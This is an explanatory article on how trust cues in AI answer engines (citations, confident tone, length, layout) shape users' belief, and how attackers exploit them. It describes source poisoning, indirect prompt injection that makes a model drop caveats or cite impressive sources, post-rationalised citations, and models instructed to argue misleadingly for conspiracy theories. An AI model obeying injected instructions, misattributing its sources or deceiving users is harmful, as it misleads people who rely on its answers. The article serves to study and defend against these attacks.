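# Adversarial exploitation of trust cues in AI-generated answers

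## What trust cues are and how an AI answer acquires them

An answer engine, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT with search, searches the web or a store of documents and writes one answer, usually with citations. Users get a finished text instead of the page of links an older search engine gave, and they have to decide how far to believe it. Opening every source would settle much of that, but it takes more time than most people want to spend. So they rely partly on trust cues, which are visible features of an answer that users read as signs of reliability, such as a footnote number, the name of an agency or a firm tone. Adversarial exploitation of trust cues means getting those features onto answers that are unreliable, or that serve the interests of whoever put them there.

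The idea of trust cues is older than language models. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), which applies research on website credibility to AI, defines a cue as any information in a system that can contribute to a user's trust judgment. The definition is deliberately broad because a cue need not reflect actual quality. It draws on a theory that people judge information in two ways. In systematic processing, they read and weigh the content, while in heuristic processing, they notice a cue and apply a rule of thumb, such as that authorities are usually right or that a page with many links must be thorough. People fall back on rules of thumb when they lack the motivation or ability to evaluate the content, and someone asking about an unfamiliar subject often lacks the ability. When B. J. Fogg surveyed 2,500 people about how they judged websites, they mentioned the look of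 the design most often.

Language models readily produce such features. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, call this "expert mimicry" and list citations, structured responses, assertive phrasing and confident tone as examples. They worry that users mistake polish for reliability. The resulting error, accepting an AI answer when it is wrong, is usually called overreliance.

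Suppose a user asks an answer engine whether a certain space heater is under a safety recall. The main kinds of cue could all turn up in one reply:

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Citation | A small raised number after the sentence about the recall |
| Named source | "According to the national product safety agency" |
| Confident wording | "This model is safe to use", with no hedge |
| Length and detail | Three paragraphs with serial numbers and production dates |
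| Layout | A verdict in bold above a tidy list |
| Link | A clickable government web address |
| Branding | The logo of a well-known assistant above the text |

Some trust cues give the user something to inspect, while others only suggest that something exists. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) distinguishes "material verification support", such as a working link, from "verification signifiers", words that invoke research or experts without showing any. In 368,644 recorded exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the assistants' answers contained verification signifiers and 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The gap is probably somewhat smaller on screen, since exported conversations do not always keep the links the user saw.

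*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. A link can do both, because it helps users who click it check the answer and also reassures those who don't click. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that showing sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation tested, at least on factual and technical questions.

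### From question to screen

Most answer engines rely on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model alone answers from what it learned in training. With RAG, software first fetches passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them. The heater question goes through four stages before an answer appears, and different people control the cues at each stage.

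The first step is retrieval. In OpenAI's web search tool, the model's output determines whether a search happens, and the model can then open pages and look for text within them. The company that runs the search decides how to rank results, the application's developer can restrict the search to as many as 100 domains or block as many, and web publishers determine what there is to find. A search product may also answer without searching. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 and found no recorded page visit behind 15.6% of them, although every model was in search mode. The logs were incomplete, and newer models have since replaced the ones studied.

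Next, the model takes the question, the developer's instructions and the retrieved passages as one long input and generates the text that follows. This step determines the answer's tone, length and layout, and which authorities it names. The provider shapes these through training and the developer through instructions, while whoever wrote the retrieved pages has some influence through their wording. A finished sentence about the heater looks the same whether it came from a retrieved page or from the model's training.

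*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes systems that add citations while writing an answer from systems that write the answer first and then look for sources. The second method carries a higher risk of mismatch because the answer is written before its source is found. With the first method, the model generates the citations as part of the text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Citation Formatting*, describes how this works. The developer gives each document an identifier and shows the model what a citation marker looks like. The model writes markers into its answer, and ordinary code then turns them into links. The guide's suggested instructions tell the model never to invent identifiers, which would be unnecessary if the markers came from a log.

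Developers can also instruct a model to cite heavily. One prompt in *VeriCite* (2025), a method that later checks the citations it produces, requires at least one cited passage in every sentence. OpenAI's guide includes an optional instruction that more than half of the citations come from "widely recognized authoritative outlets". Both requests are reasonable, but they mean that many citations to well-known outlets may reflect the prompt as much as the evidence.

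Anthropic's *Citations* describes a design in which software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model outputs pointers to those sentences, and software copies out the passage at each pointer. This prevents the model from quoting passages that don't exist, but the model can still point to a passage that doesn't support the claim.

Display is the last stage, and the application's developer controls it. OpenAI requires developers to show citations as prominent, clickable links. These citations are often only a selection of the pages consulted, and the application has to request the full list separately. In the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten sites per answer and cited a median of five.

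### What a citation marker records

OpenAI's technical reference describes a web citation as one for a resource "used to generate a model response", but a citation marker alone doesn't show that the model used the source. Citation support means that the cited text backs the claim, while citation faithfulness means that the cited source led the model to make the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document was among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal influence on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may take "Berlin" from a retrieved page, or may produce it from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree, and the printed answer is the same in both cases. They call the second case post-rationalisation, and it accounted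 for up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control. A model answered questions from five passages, citing one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words of the answer onto the end of a passage the model had not cited, left the passage that supported the claim where it was, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker; after the change it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, showed no improvement.

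These figures are not directly comparable with the 57%, because the earlier experiment used a much larger model and scored only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan's model is small by commercial standards, so their rates are weak evidence about the newest products. Their test also detects only the unfaithful citations that a few matching words can move, so the rates may leave out others that the model added after the fact.

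In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) give some evidence about why this happens. They ran another small model twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then swapped internal signals between the runs to see which ones made the model more likely to open a citation instead of ending the sentence. That choice depended a good deal on a shallow match, the same name appearing in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They suggest that the process that places the citation can run alongside the process that produces the answer, without depending on it.

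### When a cue is informative

None of this makes cues worthless. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) sets out the lens model, a scheme from the psychology of judgment in which a person cannot observe a quality directly and infers it from cues that relate to it in complicated ways. How far a cue should move someone depends on how often it appears on correct answers compared with wrong ones. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability:

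P(correct | cue) = P(cue | correct) × P(correct) ÷ [P(cue | correct) × P(correct) + P(cue | wrong) × P(wrong)]

In an example with made-up figures, an engine gets 80% of its answers right, and a citation appears on 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 78 have a citation, and 72 of those (about 92%) are correct. Of the 22 without one, only 8 (about 36%) are correct. Users who learn to trust cited answers and doubt uncited ones are therefore behaving sensibly.

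Now suppose the wrong answers also carry citations 90% of the time. Of the 90 cited answers, 72 are correct and 18 are wrong, so the share that is correct falls from 92% to 80%, which is what the user would have believed without looking at the citation. The engine is as accurate as before, but a user who still assumes 92% expects about 7 errors among the cited answers when there are 18.

An attack on a particular topic can do more harm than this because it also lowers accuracy on that topic. If false pages reduce the engine's accuracy on questions about the heater to 50%, and citations still appear on 90% of both correct and incorrect answers, a cited answer is right half the time, while the user still assumes it is right 92% of the time.

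Economists call this problem the collapse of a signal. A signal separates good senders from bad ones when it is harder for the bad ones to send. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) argues that if AI makes the signal equally easy for both to send, it no longer distinguishes them, but if AI halves the effort for both, some difference remains. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found a similar collapse in a labour market. Before language models, a proposal written for a specific job gave some indication of the worker's ability. After their mass adoption, proposals no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job, and employers' willingness to pay for a strong proposal fell sharply.

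Those employers adjusted, but other people apparently do not. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the spread of AI writing tools. Users of answer engines are probably closer to this second group, because an employer finds out whether the job got done, while someone who reads a wrong answer about a heater may never learn that it was wrong.

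### How cues come loose from reliability

In source poisoning, an attacker places false or promotional content where an answer engine will retrieve it, without altering the engine. The heater's seller might publish several pages stating that no recall exists, and the engine might then summarise them accurately and cite them properly. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit, notes that such content can target one specific question. It also lists a subtler form, in which part of a retrieved document imitates a separate document whose title, author and date the attacker chooses.

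An attacker can also instruct the model through indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page, email, shared document or support ticket. This works because the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page both arrive as text in the single long input described above, and the model does not reliably keep them apart. While a poisoned page contributes a false claim, an injected instruction can also change how the model presents claims from other pages, for example by removing a caveat or naming a more impressive source.

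The remaining route, preference training, needs no attacker. It trains a model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. In a common version, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Like other users, raters cannot see correctness directly, so they infer it from cues. If they tend to prefer answers with more citations or a surer tone when nobody has checked them, training will make both cues more common in wrong answers as well as right ones, which raises P(cue | wrong) in Bayes' rule.

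The security field defines part of this as ATLAS technique AML.T0067, "LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation", in which adversaries use prompts to manipulate parts of a model's response so that it appears trustworthy to the user. The entry lists the language of the answer, links, recommended follow-up actions, the metadata of retrieved documents, and citations. MITRE added it in March 2025, supported by a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and rates the technique "Demonstrated", a level below "Realized". Because the definition requires an adversary and a prompt, it excludes cues inflated by training.

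A sub-technique, AML.T0067.000, covers only citations and has three variants. In the heater case, a wrong citation would link to a real agency notice about another product, an invented citation would link to a notice that does not exist, and a correct citation of attacker-supplied data would link to the seller's own page, which does state that there is no recall. Users can catch the wrong citation by reading the notice. They can usually catch the invented one by clicking the link, unless an attacker has already registered the made-up address, which ATLAS lists as a separate technique. The link to the seller's page can pass both tests of a citation, because the text supports the claim and the model did rely on it, so users have to check who published the page to catch it.

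## How citations affect trust, and how often they are accurate

A citation can help readers who open it and reassure those who don't. Only the help depends on the citation's quality, so an attacker benefits mostly from the reassurance. Several experiments have tried to separate these two effects, usually by giving people answers with good citations, bad citations or none.

### Trust ratings with good and bad citations

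In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 online participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the site cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address on hover. Some participants got real search results for the text of the answer, while others got random addresses left over from earlier participants' questions.

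People already trusted answers without citations, rating them 7.73 on average on a scale from 1 to 10. Answers with one citation averaged 8.10 and those with five averaged 8.17, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that using random citations reduced it by 0.27. These estimates imply that trust was still about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The researchers conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. However, their only direct comparison of random citations with none covers only answers whose citations people had checked, and it showed no significant difference.

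The 0.27-point penalty for random citations also seems too large to be explained by participants noticing the mismatch. They could discover it only by hovering over a citation number, which they did for about a tenth of cited answers. Those answers would have to be rated about 2.7 points lower to reduce the average by 0.27. Answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below cited answers in general. Part of the penalty may reflect chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw relevant ones. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent observations, which makes such differences look more meaningful than they are. The same problem affects the estimated gain from citations, which is larger but still under a fifth of a standard deviation.

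Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much bigger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Everyone read the same nine answers, taken from Google's AI search summaries in January 2024, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Only the presentation differed between groups. One group saw plain AI answers and another saw them with clickable references. A third saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result, with a notice that AI had not produced it. The remaining groups saw coloured highlighting for uncertainty, approval figures from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a 7-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings to measure trust.

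References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. Both effects are small compared with the ordinary variation in ratings, which is more than a full point, and the gain in trust was significant for only three of the nine topics. Uncertainty highlighting had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.157 points on average. Trust fell even when the display marked well-supported statements in green as well as doubtful ones in orange.

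To test bad references, Li and Aral replaced a single link in three of the answers that each person in the reference group saw. Depending on the topic, the replacement was either a broken link or a working link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% range runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.01, so one bad link probably removes no more than around half of the trust that references add. For irrelevant pages alone, the range is far wider, from a fall of roughly 0.14 to a rise of 0.12, so it is unclear whether people reacted to them. The paper's summary, that references raise trust even when they are hallucinated, is a much stronger claim than these results support. The experiment gives fairly good evidence about one broken link among sound ones, but very little about an answer whose references are all bad.

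Li and Aral also found that people trusted the same text slightly less, by 0.043 points, when they believed AI had written it. That gap could be due to chance, since one as large appeared about 27% of the time when the researchers randomly reshuffled participants among the groups. The gap in willingness to share, 0.141 points, passed the same check, as did both effects of references. People can start out a little suspicious of AI and become less so when they see references, and here the references offset most or all of the suspicion.

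### Votes between competing answers

Paid participants may not care much about the answers they rate. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied people who asked their own questions. Their website sent each question to two anonymous AI search systems, showed both answers side by side and let the user vote for one. Between March and May 2025, it collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes. Users tended to vote for answers with more citations, and for longer answers.

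To find out whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers took roughly 800 conversations and downloaded the cited pages. A language model then labelled each pairing of a claim with a citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. They fed the counts into a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise votes into scores. In its simplest form, with one feature of the answers included, it looks like this:

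P(user prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β × d))

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two systems, and d is how far answer A exceeds answer B on the feature, after rescaling. The votes determine β. If β is zero, the feature doesn't help predict which answer wins. If β is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the systems' strengths alone.

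The coefficient β was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two systems are equally strong and answer A leads by one unit of the rescaled feature, the model predicts that A wins 57.1% of the time when the lead is in supporting citations and 56.8% when it is in irrelevant ones. One unit isn't one citation, so the coefficients don't show how many votes an extra citation adds.

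Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, so it does not show that users value an irrelevant citation as highly as a supporting one, though they come close to saying so. Users may instead prefer answers that cover more ground, which tend to make more claims and so contain more citations of both kinds. The labels are also imperfect, since a model assigned them and human experts validated only some. "Irrelevant" included near misses, such as a source on a neighbouring topic or a claim that differed slightly from the source, which nobody could spot from the answer alone.

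Still, if many users opened citations and marked answers down for bad ones, the second coefficient would probably be clearly lower than the first, and it wasn't. Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes, which could mean that they had no effect or that the subsample was too small to detect one.

### When sources help people catch errors

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their preregistered experiment, 308 US adults answered two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. In each set of four, one answer came with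 an explanation, one with three clickable sources, one with both and one with neither.

| Theta's answer | Agreed, no sources | Agreed, with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, so they did not simply make people more trusting or more suspicious overall. But explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Even with sources, about seven in ten participants accepted a wrong answer that had no explanation.

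In the same experiment, however, sources made Theta's wrong answers look better even though fewer people accepted them. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, participants rated its justification 2.81 out of 7 without sources and 3.90 with them. Participants' confidence in their final answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings of the answers, their study would have looked much like those of Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral.

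Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from researchers measuring different things. Trust ratings record people's impressions, but testing whether those impressions misled them requires measuring agreement on questions with known answers. Neither trust experiment scored participants on telling right answers from wrong ones, so neither could have detected the benefit that Kim and colleagues found.

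The content of the sources matters at least as much. Kim and colleagues took their sources from the answer engine Perplexity and found that all were real, relevant and generally accurate. Participants who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer, and 45 wrote that they had overruled Theta when its sources contradicted it. In Ding's experiment the citations were random addresses, so readers could not use them to correct a wrong answer. In Li and Aral's, only one link was faulty, and readers would have had to click it to notice.

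In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 participants to rate the accuracy of true, subtly false and wildly false answers on a 5-point scale. One wildly false answer claimed that swallowed gum wraps itself around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. One group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for the question, so they could check the answer without clicking. About 91% of the screenshots contained at least one correct answer. This group rated the subtly false answers 3.37, compared with 3.66 among people who saw no results, and the wildly false answers 2.65, compared with 3.01. The two groups' ratings of true answers were almost the same. A third group, which ran its own searches, identified false answers about as well as the screenshot group and rated true answers slightly higher than the other groups did.

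Participants in both search groups ended with a lower opinion of the AI. This is awkward for companies because a feature that helps users catch errors can also make the product look worse.

Łajewska and Balog directly pointed out answers' flaws to readers. They asked 21 crowd workers to compare a good answer with a poor one and choose the one they trusted more. The workers chose first without notes and then with truthful notes, such as that an answer had no traceable origin. They chose the good answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing the notes and in 165 afterwards. The sample is very small, and the workers may have guessed what the notes were for because they had just judged the same pair without them.

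All three studies gave people honest material, so they provide limited evidence about attacks. A reader who checks a source can catch a wrong answer if the page contradicts it. But if an attacker wrote the page to agree with the wrong answer, checking it will confirm the error, and careful readers may end up more convinced than careless ones. None of the three studies tested that situation, and Nahar and colleagues list irrelevant and inaccurate search results as a subject for later work. Their findings and Kim's are good evidence that sources help against a model's own mistakes, but not that they help against source poisoning.

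### How often people check

Even when nobody planted the error, citations help mostly when people check them. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked in every task that offered one. Participants answered correctly 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't. Careful people may both click more and answer better, so clicking may not explain the whole gap. If clicking alone caused the ten-point fall in agreement with the wrong answers Theta gave without an explanation, it changed the outcome in a little over a third of the cases where people clicked.

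In Ding's experiment, people who checked a citation rated the answer lower. The researchers did not assign anyone to check, so this does not establish that checking lowers trust. Doubt may well have prompted the check. Ding and colleagues interpret the result this way, based on a theory that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. They also expected people who came across a random citation to trust later answers less, but found no sign of this.

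Evidence from real use is thinner. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, cite a July 2025 analysis by the Pew Research Center of how Americans behave on Google when an AI summary appears. Biswas and Lin, in their study of recorded chatbot conversations, looked at what users typed next. They separated checking, such as asking for a source, from challenging, such as proposing a correction. Each study counts something different:

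| Study | Setting | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Paid participants, own questions | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Paid participants, set questions | Clicking at least one source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Pew, cited by Aral and colleagues | Real Google searches | Clicking an ordinary search result | 8% of visits with an AI summary, 15% without |
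| Biswas and Lin | Real chatbot conversations | Checking or challenging in the next message | 28.7% of relevant replies |

The Pew figures cover ordinary results, not the sources an AI summary cites, so they only suggest that people browse less once they have a summary. They also compare different searches, and Google may show summaries more often for questions that need only a short answer.

The figure from Biswas and Lin, the highest in the table, covers only users who replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. It leaves out everyone who read the answer and left, so it is not the share of all users who verify what they are told. It also combines requests for evidence with outright disagreement. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the answer comes from the same system that made the claim. But the records do not include clicks or outside browsing, so a user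 who opened a source and was satisfied counts as accepting the claim. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample the model had labelled as checking and 92% of a sample it had labelled as challenging.

Users' scrutiny of answers in these conversations was very uneven. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged answers in over 70% of their replies, so the average rate of checking describes few users. Such conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks. Answers containing a web address also drew more scrutiny. Relative to acceptance, checking was 1.73 times as likely after such answers and challenging 1.86 times as likely, after adjustment for topic, platform and length. This does not fit well with the idea that links simply make people less careful, but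 it may only mean that disputed subjects attract both links and arguments. Few of the recorded answers contained web addresses, so the estimate also covers an unusual set of cases.

### How often citations support the claims

With so little checking, it matters how accurate the citations are. Aral and colleagues summarise a clinician-validated 2025 audit of several language models with web access. For a top system, roughly 30% of claims lacked support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers lacked complete support. Across all the systems, the range was 50% to 90%. Aral and colleagues describe this as the share of statements without support, but it fits the top system's figures only if it is the share of answers without complete support.

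The audit's two figures for the top system suggest that either its answers made only about two claims each or its unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the answers. If every answer made five claims, and each claim had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, about 83% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, but the audit found that nearly half did. If the unsupported claims are concentrated, a reader who checks one citation also learns something about the rest of the answer.

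The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search engines could correctly attribute quotations from known publications. In its first test, as Aral and colleagues report, ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. A follow-up in 2025 found that AI search engines cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time, with xAI's Grok wrong 94% of the time. These tests show that engines can confidently name the wrong source, but the error rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary answers, because tracing a quotation to its source is probably harder than citing a page the engine has just retrieved.

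Citation errors go back to the first answer engines. Liu, Zhang and Liang evaluated several engines in 2023 and, according to Kim and colleagues, frequently found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Li and Aral collected nine answers from Google in January 2024 while preparing their experiment, and two already had faulty references. One, on how governments fight inflation, recommended higher spending and lower taxes and cited an article about fighting deflation. The other restricted a vaccine booster to people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range. Nobody had attacked the engine, and both cited pages were on roughly the right subject, so a reader who only glanced at them might have been satisfied.

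A citation can also support its claim but point to a poor source. Aral and colleagues ran thousands of identical searches in 2024 and 2025 and compared Google's AI answers with its ordinary results, using a public database that rates the credibility of media outlets. The AI answers drew on significantly more low-credibility sources and significantly fewer high-credibility ones. In 2025, 92% of AI answers to most kinds of question included references, but only 50% of those about Covid did.

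The audits date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced the systems they tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to what users would see at the end of 2026. They also measure whether cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true. An unsupported claim may still be correct, for example when the model learned the fact in training and cited a page that doesn't mention it. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how often citations appear on wrong answers compared with right ones, which even a flawless audit of support would not measure. Estimating that would require an audit that scores the same answers for both accuracy and citations.

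## How confident wording, length, layout and factual detail affect belief

Even when an answer has no citations, readers judge it partly by its tone, length and layout. These cues are harder to test than citations because lengthening an answer usually adds content too, and a hedge that reflects the model's actual uncertainty is useful information. The most informative experiments therefore check whether a cue helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more likely to believe both.

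### Confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Chatbots don't normally display these figures. The 301 participants, all US residents, saw only the question, the answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

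The researchers scored these estimates in two ways. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. It sorts the N estimates into bands by confidence, with n_b estimates in band b, and averages the gaps:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |average confidence in band b − share correct in band b|

If someone estimates a 90% chance that each answer in a batch is correct, and 60% of them are, the gap is 0.30. Discrimination measures whether people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

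When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the models were right. Participants scored 0.59 to 0.60 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones across the three models tested, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the information in the models' confidence about which answers were doubtful. Calibration error in the GPT-3.5 experiments was about 0.29, whether or not participants considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

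The study's design partly explains the overestimation. The researchers chose questions spread across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set even if their expectations were sensible. But the design doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the set included many answers that the model had low confidence in.

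In a second round, Steyvers and colleagues had the models' explanations open with wording that was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Participants' belief in the answers rose with each step for all three models. The researchers used each wording equally often on each question, regardless of the model's real confidence, so the wording gave no indication of whether the answer was right. Participants had no way of knowing this, so it was reasonable for them to rely on the wording.

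### Length and layout

The same experiments compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short explanations (24 to 34 words), and bare answers of about nine words, which gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Participants believed longer answers more. Yet their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, so the extra text made them more confident without helping them spot errors.

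The longer versions in this test gave the same answer but more reasons, so the test did not isolate the effect of length. A randomised trial on academic peer review, cited by Steyvers and colleagues, did so better. Readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information. The trial is indirect evidence about chatbots, but it is consistent with the tendency of Search Arena users to vote for longer answers.

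Length matters less when people have strong arguments to consider. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had an AI argue against it. In one version, they told the AI to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive. These replies were roughly half as long and reduced belief in the conspiracy about as much as the full-length ones. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss. The AI could also choose what to cut, and presumably kept its best points.

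Evidence on layout is thinner. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that people trust fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they are accurate. In the paper's own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about two thirds of the chatbot users said they had come across hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. Of those, 58% said poor content quality had alerted them to the error. People who rely on poor quality to spot errors will miss the well-written ones, and they won't know how many they have missed.

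In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot exchange, some with a high- or low-confidence label. The only layout difference was in the label, which appeared either as plain text under the answer or in a more prominent bubble. Participants had a slightly better overall impression of the chatbot with the plain-text label, but ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence about layout in general, because the study did not compare the same answer formatted as a list and as a dense paragraph.

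### Explanations of wrong answers

A model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers.

In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to spot flaws in the model's explanations, so overruling it did not make them more accurate.

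*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared explanations with retrieved passages as aids to judging claims. Users' average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgment was wrong. Both ordinary explanations and contrastive ones, which argue for and against a claim, left users less confident than retrieved passages did. But confidence fell for correct judgments as well as wrong ones, so hearing both sides made people more cautious in general.

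Whereas the models in those studies were mistaken, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to mislead in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

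Participants also thought better of the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. They considered the two about equally unbiased. An automated fact-check rated 26.5% of the misleading AI's relevant claims as clearly false, compared with 11.8% for the other AI. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI encouraged their suspicions while the other challenged them, which may explain some of the difference in ratings.

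The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After a second conversation in which an AI admitted the deception and corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. In a later experiment, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. Clearly false claims fell to 5.9% when it argued for the conspiracy, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, about a third of its earlier size. Arguments against conspiracies worked about as well as before.

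### Factual detail and persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion can show which kinds of text change people's minds, but they don't measure overreliance. A reader who accepts a wrong answer about whether a heater is under recall has made an error, but someone who changes their mind about a tax has not necessarily made one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be persuasive. Appeals to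 the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique based on sympathetic listening, both did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

To see why facts worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training. However, the researchers randomised the strategies and models, not the number of claims. An instruction that adds claims can also change a reply's length or other features, so these figures don't isolate the effect of factual detail.

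Accuracy often suffered. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. But for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to use facts cut the share from 78% to 62%. The researchers also trained models to persuade. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift opinion, and the system then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. In another, the model learned to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table gives the effects of both methods on open models, along with two other comparisons:

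| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
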